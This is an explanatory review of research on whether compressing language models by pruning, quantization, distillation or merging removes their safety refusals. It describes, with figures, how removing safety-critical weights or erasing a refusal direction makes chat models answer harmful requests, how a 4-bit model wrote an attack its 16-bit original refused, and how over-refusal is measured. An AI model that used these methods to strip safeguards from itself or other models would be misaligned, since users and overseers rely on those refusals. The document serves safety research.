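# Does compressing a language model remove its refusals? Suppressive mechanisms under pruning, quantization, distillation and merging

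## What compression changes in a model, and what safety training adds

Model compression means reducing the memory or computation a trained neural network needs while keeping as much of its ability as possible. With large language models, engineers mostly do this by deleting some of the network's numbers (pruning), storing the numbers less precisely (quantization), or training a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation). Merging, a related technique, combines several models into one. Most models that people compress have already gone through safety training, which teaches them to refuse requests for things like malware or weapon instructions. Many researchers have tested whether these refusals survive compression.

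Compression does not always remove a model's refusals, but it can. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a harmful request put to Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The model refused when its weights were stored at 16 bits each. At 4 bits, with no retraining and no trick in the prompt, it wrote out a complete attack. Rounding the weights cannot teach a model anything about attacks, so the 16-bit model must already have had what it needed to write one.

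That single case raises a general question. When an aligned model (one that has gone through safety training) refuses, is the unwanted behavior gone, or is it still present but suppressed?

If the behavior is gone, removing parts of the model or making them less precise cannot bring it back. The damaged model might stop refusing, but its answers should be useless. If the behavior is only being held back, damaging the parts that hold it back should release it. The released answers should be about as good as the model's other work, provided the parts that write answers are intact. A part that makes some output less likely is called a suppressive component, and removing it makes that output more likely.

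Such suppressive components would make compressed models unsafe only if compression damaged them more than the rest of the model. If the damage were even, the model would get worse at both refusing and answering. If the suppression is stronger than it needs to be, it may survive compression intact.

Some direct evidence suggests that safety training leaves a model's ability to write harmful answers in place. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports experiments that pruned the weights models depend on to write such answers. In an aligned Llama model and in aligned versions of OLMo, harmful output fell and stayed down even after the researchers disabled refusal. If safety training had already removed the function of those weights, pruning them would not have had this effect.

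A developer can also reduce the ability itself. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity material from part of the model's training. Its announcement described how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this frank account unusual for a model launch. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, reports that the score on Moonshot's own exploit-writing test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The score stayed high, so most of the skill evidently came from other parts of training. Compression cannot undo the loss, because no component suppresses the missing skill.

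### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and they differ for every text.

Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several attention heads, and each head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a single number.

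What connects the layers is the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as follows, where $x^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that stands for one token as it enters layer $l$ (the attention block also reads the lists for earlier tokens):

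$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. Since each block only adds to the stream, a later block can reinforce or cancel what an earlier one added, which makes suppression possible.

Some recent models differ from this design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3 picks 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. It also replaces the residual stream's plain running sum with selective retrieval from earlier layers, according to Moonshot's product site (Kimi, 2026). Most of the research on refusal and compression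 concerns smaller models with the ordinary residual stream.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, including plenty of material that the developer would not want it to repeat on request. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to train it on example conversations, some of which show a harmful request and a polite refusal. They usually add preference optimization, which adjusts the weights to make the preferred of two answers to the same prompt more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback achieves a similar result using a separate model that scores answers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists these among the common ways to align a model.

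Safety training methods all score what the model writes. A model that has lost the ability to explain how to build a bomb therefore scores as well as one that has kept the ability but reliably refuses. The training objective does not determine which model a developer gets, but there is reason to expect the smaller change, which is to add a refusal and leave the ability in place. *SafeStart* (2026) summarizes several earlier studies that found alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, so an attacker who can supply a different opening may get the harmful answer.

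The stages are less separate than this account suggests, and a model's refusals may come from more than one of them. In the pruning experiments on harmful answers, Qwen models that had only been pretrained also produced refusals. The experiments also included a Mistral chat model that its developer had instruction-tuned without explicit safety training.

### Four ways to make a model cheaper

**Pruning** sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of a model. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes entire channels; other structured methods remove heads or layers. The 2:4 pattern falls between the two. It removes two weights from every block of four, which lets some graphics processors run the model faster. The regular patterns reduce ability more. On two Llama models, where uncompressed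 performance is scored as 100, removing half the weights individually left a score of about 88 with the best method. The 2:4 pattern left 75 at best and structured pruning 69, whereas storing the weights in 8 bits left 97 or more. Pruning suits people who need a model with fewer or narrower layers, say for a small device. They often retrain the model briefly afterwards to repair it, which researchers call healing. Mixture-of-experts models allow a variant that needs no new weights file, in which the operator runs fewer experts per token to save time.

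**Quantization** rounds a model's numbers so that each takes fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Operators may round only the weights, or also the activations and the key-value cache, which stores information about earlier tokens for the attention heads and grows with the length of the conversation. GPTQ and AWQ, two methods common in the literature, round weights after training. Both run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to determine what to preserve. GGUF is a file format popular for running models on one's own computer, with precisions from about 8 bits down to 2. Rounding a finished model is called post-training quantization. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding during training so that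 the weights can adapt to it.

Quantization is the operation ordinary users are most likely to meet. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.67 million public models in February 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, among the site's most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Two of the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025 were 4-bit versions of small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. Saving space matters even more for large models. Kimi K3 would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and Moonshot released it in July 2026 with its weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each block of 32 weights shares a scale factor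 (*QATFactory*, 2026). Moonshot used quantization-aware training from the supervised stage onward, so most of the training that could teach K3 to refuse took the rounding into account.

**Distillation** trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs or internal states. The teacher itself is not compressed, because the student has its own weights and learns only what the teacher's behavior on the chosen training texts conveys. Companies use distillation to make small versions of their large models, and increasingly for other purposes. The third-party research notes *Kimi K3* report that Moonshot trained nine specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one. NVIDIA (2026) combined distillation with quantization to make a 4-bit version of its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, training the student with the same rounding that would apply in use.

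**Merging** combines the weights of several models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why the models generally need to descend from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so each neuron keeps roughly the same function in every descendant and averaging can still work, whereas neurons in separately trained networks don't correspond. Merging appeals to hobbyists and small teams because it can combine, for example, a mathematics model and a coding model at almost no cost, and toolkits such as MergeKit have made it easy. Merged models accounted for only 1.3% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' 2025 figures.

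People also apply several of these operations to the same model. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports that merged models in the Darwin family had been downloaded more than 96,000 times by April 2026. About two thirds of those downloads were of versions that third parties had repackaged, mostly as quantized GGUF files. These versions are at least two steps removed from any model the original developers trained.

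### Measuring refusal

Most studies of safety under compression report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Despite the name, the request may be a plain question. In other tests, it comes with an adversarial prompt, which is text designed to make the model comply, or the testers manipulate how the model picks its tokens. Chhabra and Khalili manipulated token choice when they tested the uncompressed Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful instructions. The attack success rate was 0.6% when they kept the markers that normally enclose a user's message, and 27% when they left them out. Attack success rates from different studies may therefore measure quite different things. Chhabra and Khalili also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a common shortcut that can count gibberish from a badly damaged model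 as compliance.

The opposite failure is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It often occurs when an innocent prompt contains alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so attack success and over-refusal rates mean little without each other. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that an intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After whole layers were removed and the model was healed on training text with no safety examples, it refused 50% and 6%. Judged on over-refusal alone, this looks like a large improvement, even though the model also refused far fewer unsafe prompts.

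Figures like these are why a compressed model counts as a different model from the one its developer tested. It keeps the name and usually most of the ability, but its weights have changed, which changes the probability of every token it might produce. The effect on refusal can be anywhere from negligible to drastic. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared quantized versions of six small models with their originals. In GGUF files of five bits or more, the refusal rate, as judged by another language model, moved by less than three percentage points. In a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, it fell by 68 points while the score for answer quality went up. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization sometimes strengthens refusal.

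The person running a compressed model often can't tell whether compression has changed its behavior. NVIDIA made Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, but anyone can download another company's quantized version, Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF*, and start it with a single command. Customers of hosted services may not know which precision they are getting. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other companies' deployments of its open models. Moonshot responded by publishing checks for those companies, including a long mathematics test meant to expose damage from quantization. The checks cover settings, image reading, visual reasoning, mathematics, tool use and coding, but not refusal.

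## How one part of a network can hold back another

Whether compression can bring back an unwanted behavior depends on how training stopped it. Suppose a model used to explain how to pick a lock but, after further training, no longer does. Training may have erased the ability from the weights. It may instead have left the ability running and added a part that cancels its output, which is called inhibition. A third possibility is a bypass, where training changed an earlier stage so that the parts that write the explanation no longer get the input that activates them. The model could also use gating, which means it withholds the explanation only when it detects a cue in the prompt, such as a mention of burglary. Gating has to work together with inhibition or a bypass, because detecting a cue does not by itself stop anything.

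Researchers can tell these apart, at least in principle, by ablation, which means disabling a part of the network and measuring what changes.

| How training stopped the behavior | Disable the parts that produce it | Disable what training added |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | No such parts remain | The behavior stays away |
| Inhibition | The behavior becomes even less likely | The behavior returns |
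| Bypass | Little changes, because the parts were already idle | The behavior returns, but the addition may be spread over too many weights to disable as a unit |
| Gating | The behavior also disappears on prompts without the cue | The behavior returns on prompts with the cue and stays the same on others |

Removing a component that suppresses a behavior increases that behavior. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) looked for the opposite, connections that help GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, write toxic text. Cutting 12 of the 11,611 connections between the model's parts lowered the average toxicity of its output on toxic prompts from about 0.45 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, and hardly affected ordinary text. Because toxicity fell, those connections were producing it rather than suppressing it.

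A part can also suppress an output indirectly. The probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, so a part that makes "Sorry" more likely as the first word makes every other opening less likely. Such a part counts as a suppressive component even if it has no connection to the parts that would produce the harmful answer.

### Suppressive heads in ordinary language models

The best-understood examples are unrelated to safety. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small almost always prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced which of the model's 144 attention heads cause this. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and found that it averaged 3.56 in favor of the correct name. To disable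 a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, because setting the output to zero gave noisy results. To isolate a head's direct influence on the prediction, they substituted its output from one such sentence only where it feeds directly into the prediction.

Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output, and interfering with them shrank the gap. Interfering with heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer) widened it. These two heads, called negative name movers, attend to names as the name movers do but lower the score of whichever name they attend to, so in the intact model they reduce the preference for the right answer.

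Four S-inhibition heads in the same circuit (S stands for the subject, here John) change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output from unrelated sentences, the name movers attended more to "John" and the gap shrank. This suppression helps the model get the answer right, so damage to a suppressive component can show up as lost capability, with no sign of bad behavior.

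*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why training would produce a head that works against the right answer. It examines head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's training data. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, naive copying would give "love", but the head lowers its score so that "war" scores highest. In the Mary and John example, the head does the same to "Mary", even though "Mary" is the correct answer there.

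McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of cases where disabling the head changed the model's predictions most, and 80% of the sample fitted this description. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the predictions remained. The head also reduces the model's overconfidence, which most heads increase. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether such heads form for this reason.

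Suppressive heads also appear in models newer and larger than GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests Gemma 3 12B on prompts where a negation requires a different answer. Giving five heads back the outputs they had without the negation shifted the model's preference toward the original answer by 21.4% on a normalized scale, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. The contrast was weaker in the 4B version, at 29.5% against 12.0%. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked name-suppressing heads through the training of models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, and found that suppression develops later than copying, as one would expect if suppression corrects a tendency the model already has. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports that suppression develops even in tiny transformers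 that only sort lists, though there the suppressing head works alongside the copying head and only slightly adjusts its result.

All of these heads come from ordinary training on text or lists, and they show that training builds suppressive components when they improve predictions. The evidence on whether safety training does the same is more mixed.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

It is hard to know everything a model can do, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small models with known abilities for *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They taught a small transformer to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, among other tasks, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. They could choose fine-tuning strings in which *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so that the model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. Models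 with little earlier practice at counting *b* took this shortcut. They call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an ability that is still there.

They then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve performance on the old task. Pruning just 5 to 15 of them restored the model's ability to count *a*'s but made it worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could also still recover the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model.

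A test on models that write children's stories is closer to safety training, because the fine-tuning was meant to stop the models from writing plot twists. One procedure reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had no twists in its pretraining data. Jain and colleagues then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% in the first model and 31% in the control. The first model's share rose faster because, unlike the control, it did not have to learn about twists from scratch.

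These results have limits. The clean pruning result required a small learning rate, which keeps weight changes small at each training step. Larger rates sometimes altered the old ability. The counting task was also designed to offer a shortcut. More important for compression, Jain and colleagues chose neurons because removing them revived the old task, whereas someone who prunes a model to save memory tries to keep its current behavior. The experiment therefore shows that a thin wrapper can exist, but not that ordinary pruning would remove it.

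Preference training on natural text produced a different picture. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic language with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular form of preference training that also penalizes departures from the original model. Their analysis rests on writing an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

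$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream. The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate neuron $i$, the function $\sigma$ turns the match between key and input into an activation, and the neuron writes the value $v_i$ to the stream. Some values promote insults and swear words.

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic keys and values barely changed, and their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. Instead, tiny changes to many earlier weights added up to an offset $\delta$ in the residual stream, so that a toxic neuron now computed $\sigma(k_i \cdot (x + \delta))$, a smaller value than before. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic keys by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary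 text as well as before.

This is a bypass rather than a compact wrapper that could be cut out. Amplifying the parts that produce the behavior revived it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the bypass differs from Jain's wrappers because the penalty for departing from the original model favors many small changes over a few large ones.

Later work found their account of DPO incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined GPT-2 medium and three newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). In each pretrained model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. This reduced toxicity by 2.5% to 24% as much as DPO did, depending on the model, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by quieting these neurons.

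The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved toward it. Some of the neurons that moved away write the opposite of a toxic direction, and DPO had increased their activation, which is inhibition rather than bypass. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activations of every neuron that had moved away from toxicity, Llama's toxicity score dropped from 0.496 to 0.278, close to the 0.241 that DPO achieved. In GPT-2 medium and Mistral, the copied activations lowered toxicity more than DPO did, but the copying had an advantage because it left out all the neurons that had moved toward toxicity.

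Yang and colleagues conclude that the toxic ability is only thinly masked, so small disruptions anywhere in the model might release it. They did not test this by damaging the models. The masking could also plausibly withstand such disruptions, because random errors partly cancel when hundreds of thousands of small contributions add up.

A change scattered across the weights can still be simple in the activations. *MetaSteer* (2026) explains why, building on work by Raina and colleagues. For two candidate next tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is $h \cdot (e_+ - e_-)$, where $h$ is the model's final activation vector and $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the output vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. The gap grows fastest when $h$ moves along the fixed direction $e_+ - e_-$, so to a first approximation DPO adds one vector to the activations, $h_{\text{DPO}} \approx h_0 + \alpha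 d$. Damage that spares most of the weights involved could still matter if it shortened that vector.

Training against toxicity teaches a model to avoid certain language everywhere, but refusal has to depend on the request. This calls for gating, and two studies of chat models describe something like it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and a harmless alternative. Some attention heads attend more to the harmful word, and others write refusal-related signals once the response begins. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes a gate in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B that triggers later heads, which amplify the refusal signal. Disabling the gate suppressed the contributions of most of the later heads tested in all three models. In Qwen3-8B, the gate supplied less than 1% of the direct contributions to the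 output, so ranking parts by direct effect would miss it.

Instructions can also keep a concept out of a model's output. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention particular concepts. Even when the model complied, linear probes could detect the forbidden concept in its activations. This is only a loose parallel to safety training, because the instruction itself put the concept into the prompt, by name or description.

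### How a small loss can cause a sudden failure

Suppose that compliance with a harmful request depends on just two parts. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. One pathway pushes toward complying and adds 3 to the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. An inhibitor subtracts 5. The total $L$ is −2, and the probability of complying is

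$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2}} \approx 0.12$$

If compression halves the inhibitor but leaves the pathway that produces the answer unchanged, the total becomes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62. Removing the inhibitor entirely raises the total to 3 and the probability to 0.95.

The log-odds rise in proportion to the damage, but the probability hardly moves while the log-odds are far below zero and climbs steeply near zero. With a stronger inhibitor that subtracts 9, the initial probability would be 0.002. Losing a third of the inhibitor would raise the probability only to 0.05, which a test with a few dozen prompts could easily miss. Losing two thirds would raise it to 0.50. A model with a wide safety margin can therefore look undamaged until most of the margin has gone.

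The change can be even more abrupt when a model is set to always pick the most likely token, as many operators do. In the original example, the model would keep refusing until the inhibitor had lost 40% of its strength, and comply every time after that. Because the first words of a response tend to determine the rest, changing a single token can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance.

The result also depends on how much compression damages the pathway. If compression halves both parts, the difference is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and the probability of complying is 0.27, so the model is still more likely to refuse. If it halves only the pathway, the probability is 0.03, and the model refuses more reliably than it did before compression.

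### When other parts make up for the loss

Real networks are harder to interpret than this sum because disabling one part changes what others do. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the gap between the names fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy "Mary" to the output, including eight that the researchers labeled backup name movers. Such compensation is called self-repair.

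Part of the recovery comes from weaker suppression. Without the name movers, "Mary" gets less of a boost, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024) explain the arithmetic in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If an early part adds $x$ to a token's score and a later part responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the net effect is $0.3x$. Disabling the early part also removes the response, so the score falls by only $0.3x$ and the early part looks less than a third as important as it is.

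Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on general text, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Some of it is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Disabling a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up what remains. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports self-repair in models trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off, which Wang and colleagues had guessed was the cause.

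Whether backups really wait for a failure is in dispute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they do not. In four chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights, they identified the one or two neurons that contribute most to judging a statement true or false. They then turned that signal down in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through none ($\lambda = 0$) to its reverse ($\lambda = -1$), and measured what each later part contributed to the verdict. A part that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. Most followed a straight line instead:

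$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term "own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and $\gamma$ is the part's fixed response to the signal. Of 81 parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 parts "counterweights" because they pull against the signal in the intact model and pull less as it weakens. The proportions may not hold for other parts of these models, because the researchers chose parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule.

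Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) discuss dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They prove that a part can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in every measurement of it in the intact model, yet become important once another part is removed. They therefore disable each candidate twice, once with the main parts working and once without them, and measure how much its effect grows. On the Mary and John task, disabling the name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

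On either account, a researcher who disables a head and sees no change in refusal has not shown that the head is irrelevant to refusal. This matters for compression because pruning and rounding alter many parts of a model at once, so they may damage both a head and the parts that would have made up for its loss.

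## The weights, directions and heads that refusal depends on

Compression can weaken refusal more than it weakens ordinary ability only if refusal depends on parts of the model that ordinary ability doesn't need. Researchers have looked for these parts in individual weights, directions in the model's activations, neurons, and attention heads. Most of the founding studies appeared in 2024 and used chat models that are now old. Later work has repeated some of the results on newer models and complicated others.

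### Weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted a pruning method to target refusal. People who prune a model to save memory score each weight by how much removing it would degrade the model, then remove the lowest-scoring weights. Wei and colleagues instead computed the scores on refusals and removed the highest-scoring weights. They used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat, which Meta released in 2023 after extensive safety training.

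Their score starts from the loss $\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is small when the model finds a given response likely. The importance of a weight $W_{ij}$ is its value times the gradient of the loss, averaged over many prompts and responses:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so the product of the weight and its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 5 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.005. The absolute value discards the sign, so a weight can score high whether it supports refusal or works against it.

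Wei and colleagues calculated the scores on two sets of text. One paired 420 harmful requests with the refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat gave to them. The other held ordinary instructions and answers, with safety-related examples filtered out. They listed the top-scoring weights for each set and subtracted the second list from the first:

$$S = S^{\text{safety}} - S^{\text{utility}}$$

What remains are safety-critical weights, which matter much for refusing and little for ordinary tasks.

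The subtraction was essential. When Wei and colleagues removed the top safety weights without it, Llama-2-7B-chat lost its safety completely, but its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Three of those tasks offer two possible answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. A model in that state can hardly do any task, including refusing. Refusing a request takes many of the same skills as fulfilling it, since the model has to understand what the user wants and write a coherent reply.

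With the subtraction, removing less than 3% of the weights drove the attack success rate close to 1 while accuracy stayed above 0.5. This held for plain requests, requests with an adversarial suffix, and requests where the testers manipulated how the model picked its tokens. Removing less than 1% was enough in the two adversarial tests.

An accuracy of 0.5, though, would mean the model had lost about 40% of its original margin over guessing. The attack success rate also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so some successes may have been poor answers. A variant of the experiment gives cleaner evidence. It removed a few ranks, the simple components that add up to a weight matrix, instead of single weights. In one case, attack success reached 0.71 on plain requests and more than 0.9 in both adversarial tests, with accuracy still at 0.58.

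Wei and colleagues also used linear probes to select attention heads. Probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring heads damaged safety less than removing the selected weights did, at the same level of model accuracy. Many parts of a model carry information about harm without causing the refusal.

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, freezing them might protect it during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights most important for safety in the 7B model and fine-tuning it on harmless instructions, which is known to erode refusal. The table shows the attack success rate on plain requests after fine-tuning.

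| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing the safety-critical weights helped preserve refusal only when the fine-tuning was very brief. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism. Keeping the safety-critical weights intact is therefore not enough to preserve refusal, at least if someone retrains the rest of the model.

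They also removed the weights with the lowest safety scores, which made the model slightly harder to attack. Removing 10% of weights at random weakened safety and pushed accuracy below 0.5. The improvement against adversarial suffixes may be partly an artifact, because the testers had optimized those suffixes for the original model. Still, the result shows that whether deleting weights makes a model less safe depends on which weights are removed.

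### Directions

A direction is a pattern across all the numbers in the residual stream. As with DPO, it can be simple even when the weights behind it are scattered. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controlled refusal in each of the chat models they examined. The usual way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, give the definition as

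$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harm}}} x^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{safe}}} x^{(l)}(p)$$

where $x^{(l)}(p)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ for prompt $p$, read at a fixed token position. The topics of the individual prompts largely average out, and what harmful requests have in common remains.

A difference between averages might be a mere by-product of refusal, so Arditi and colleagues intervened on it in two ways. To test whether refusal needs the direction, they erased it from the activations. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length one, this means

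$$\tilde{x} = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

which removes the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat r$ and leaves everything else alone. The models stopped refusing harmful requests. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it to the activations on harmless requests, and the models refused those.

Erasing the refusal direction has little effect on most measures of ability. The main exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing the direction lowered the score from 55.8 to 47.8 in Gemma 2 2B and from 52.8 to 48.7 in Llama 3 8B. Erasing a direction they had trained to have fewer side effects lowered the score less, so part of the drop came from the averaging method rather than from the loss of refusal.

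*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its one change is to subtract the average for prompts the model did not refuse from the average for prompts it did. The paper uses both interventions to check the resulting direction.

The claim that there is only one such direction has held up less well. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some were refusals of harmful requests, and others were refusals of questions too vague to answer or tasks a language model cannot perform. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles, which means they had almost nothing in common.

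Yet adding almost any of these directions had much the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. One led to refusals stressing that the model was not human, another to brief complaints about not understanding, and others to moral objections or professional disclaimers.

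Joad and colleagues report that erasing a safety direction eliminated most refusals of harmful requests but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the other kinds of request. On a pooled set of refused prompts, however, erasing the direction derived from their general safety prompts removed only 2% to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Erasing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87%. The weak pooled result is hard to reconcile with the strong result on harmful requests, but the success of the averaged direction suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a large common component.

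Joad and colleagues looked for that component with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a small number of learned features. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share and a long tail of features specific to particular topics or styles.

Wollschläger and colleagues approached the question from the other side. Rather than average over prompts, they used gradient descent to search for any direction that passed both of Arditi's tests while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found whole families of them, which they call cones. A cone with basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ contains every mixture

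$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

in which at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The cones became less reliable as dimensions were added, because more of the sampled mixtures failed to control refusal. Within Qwen2.5, larger models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

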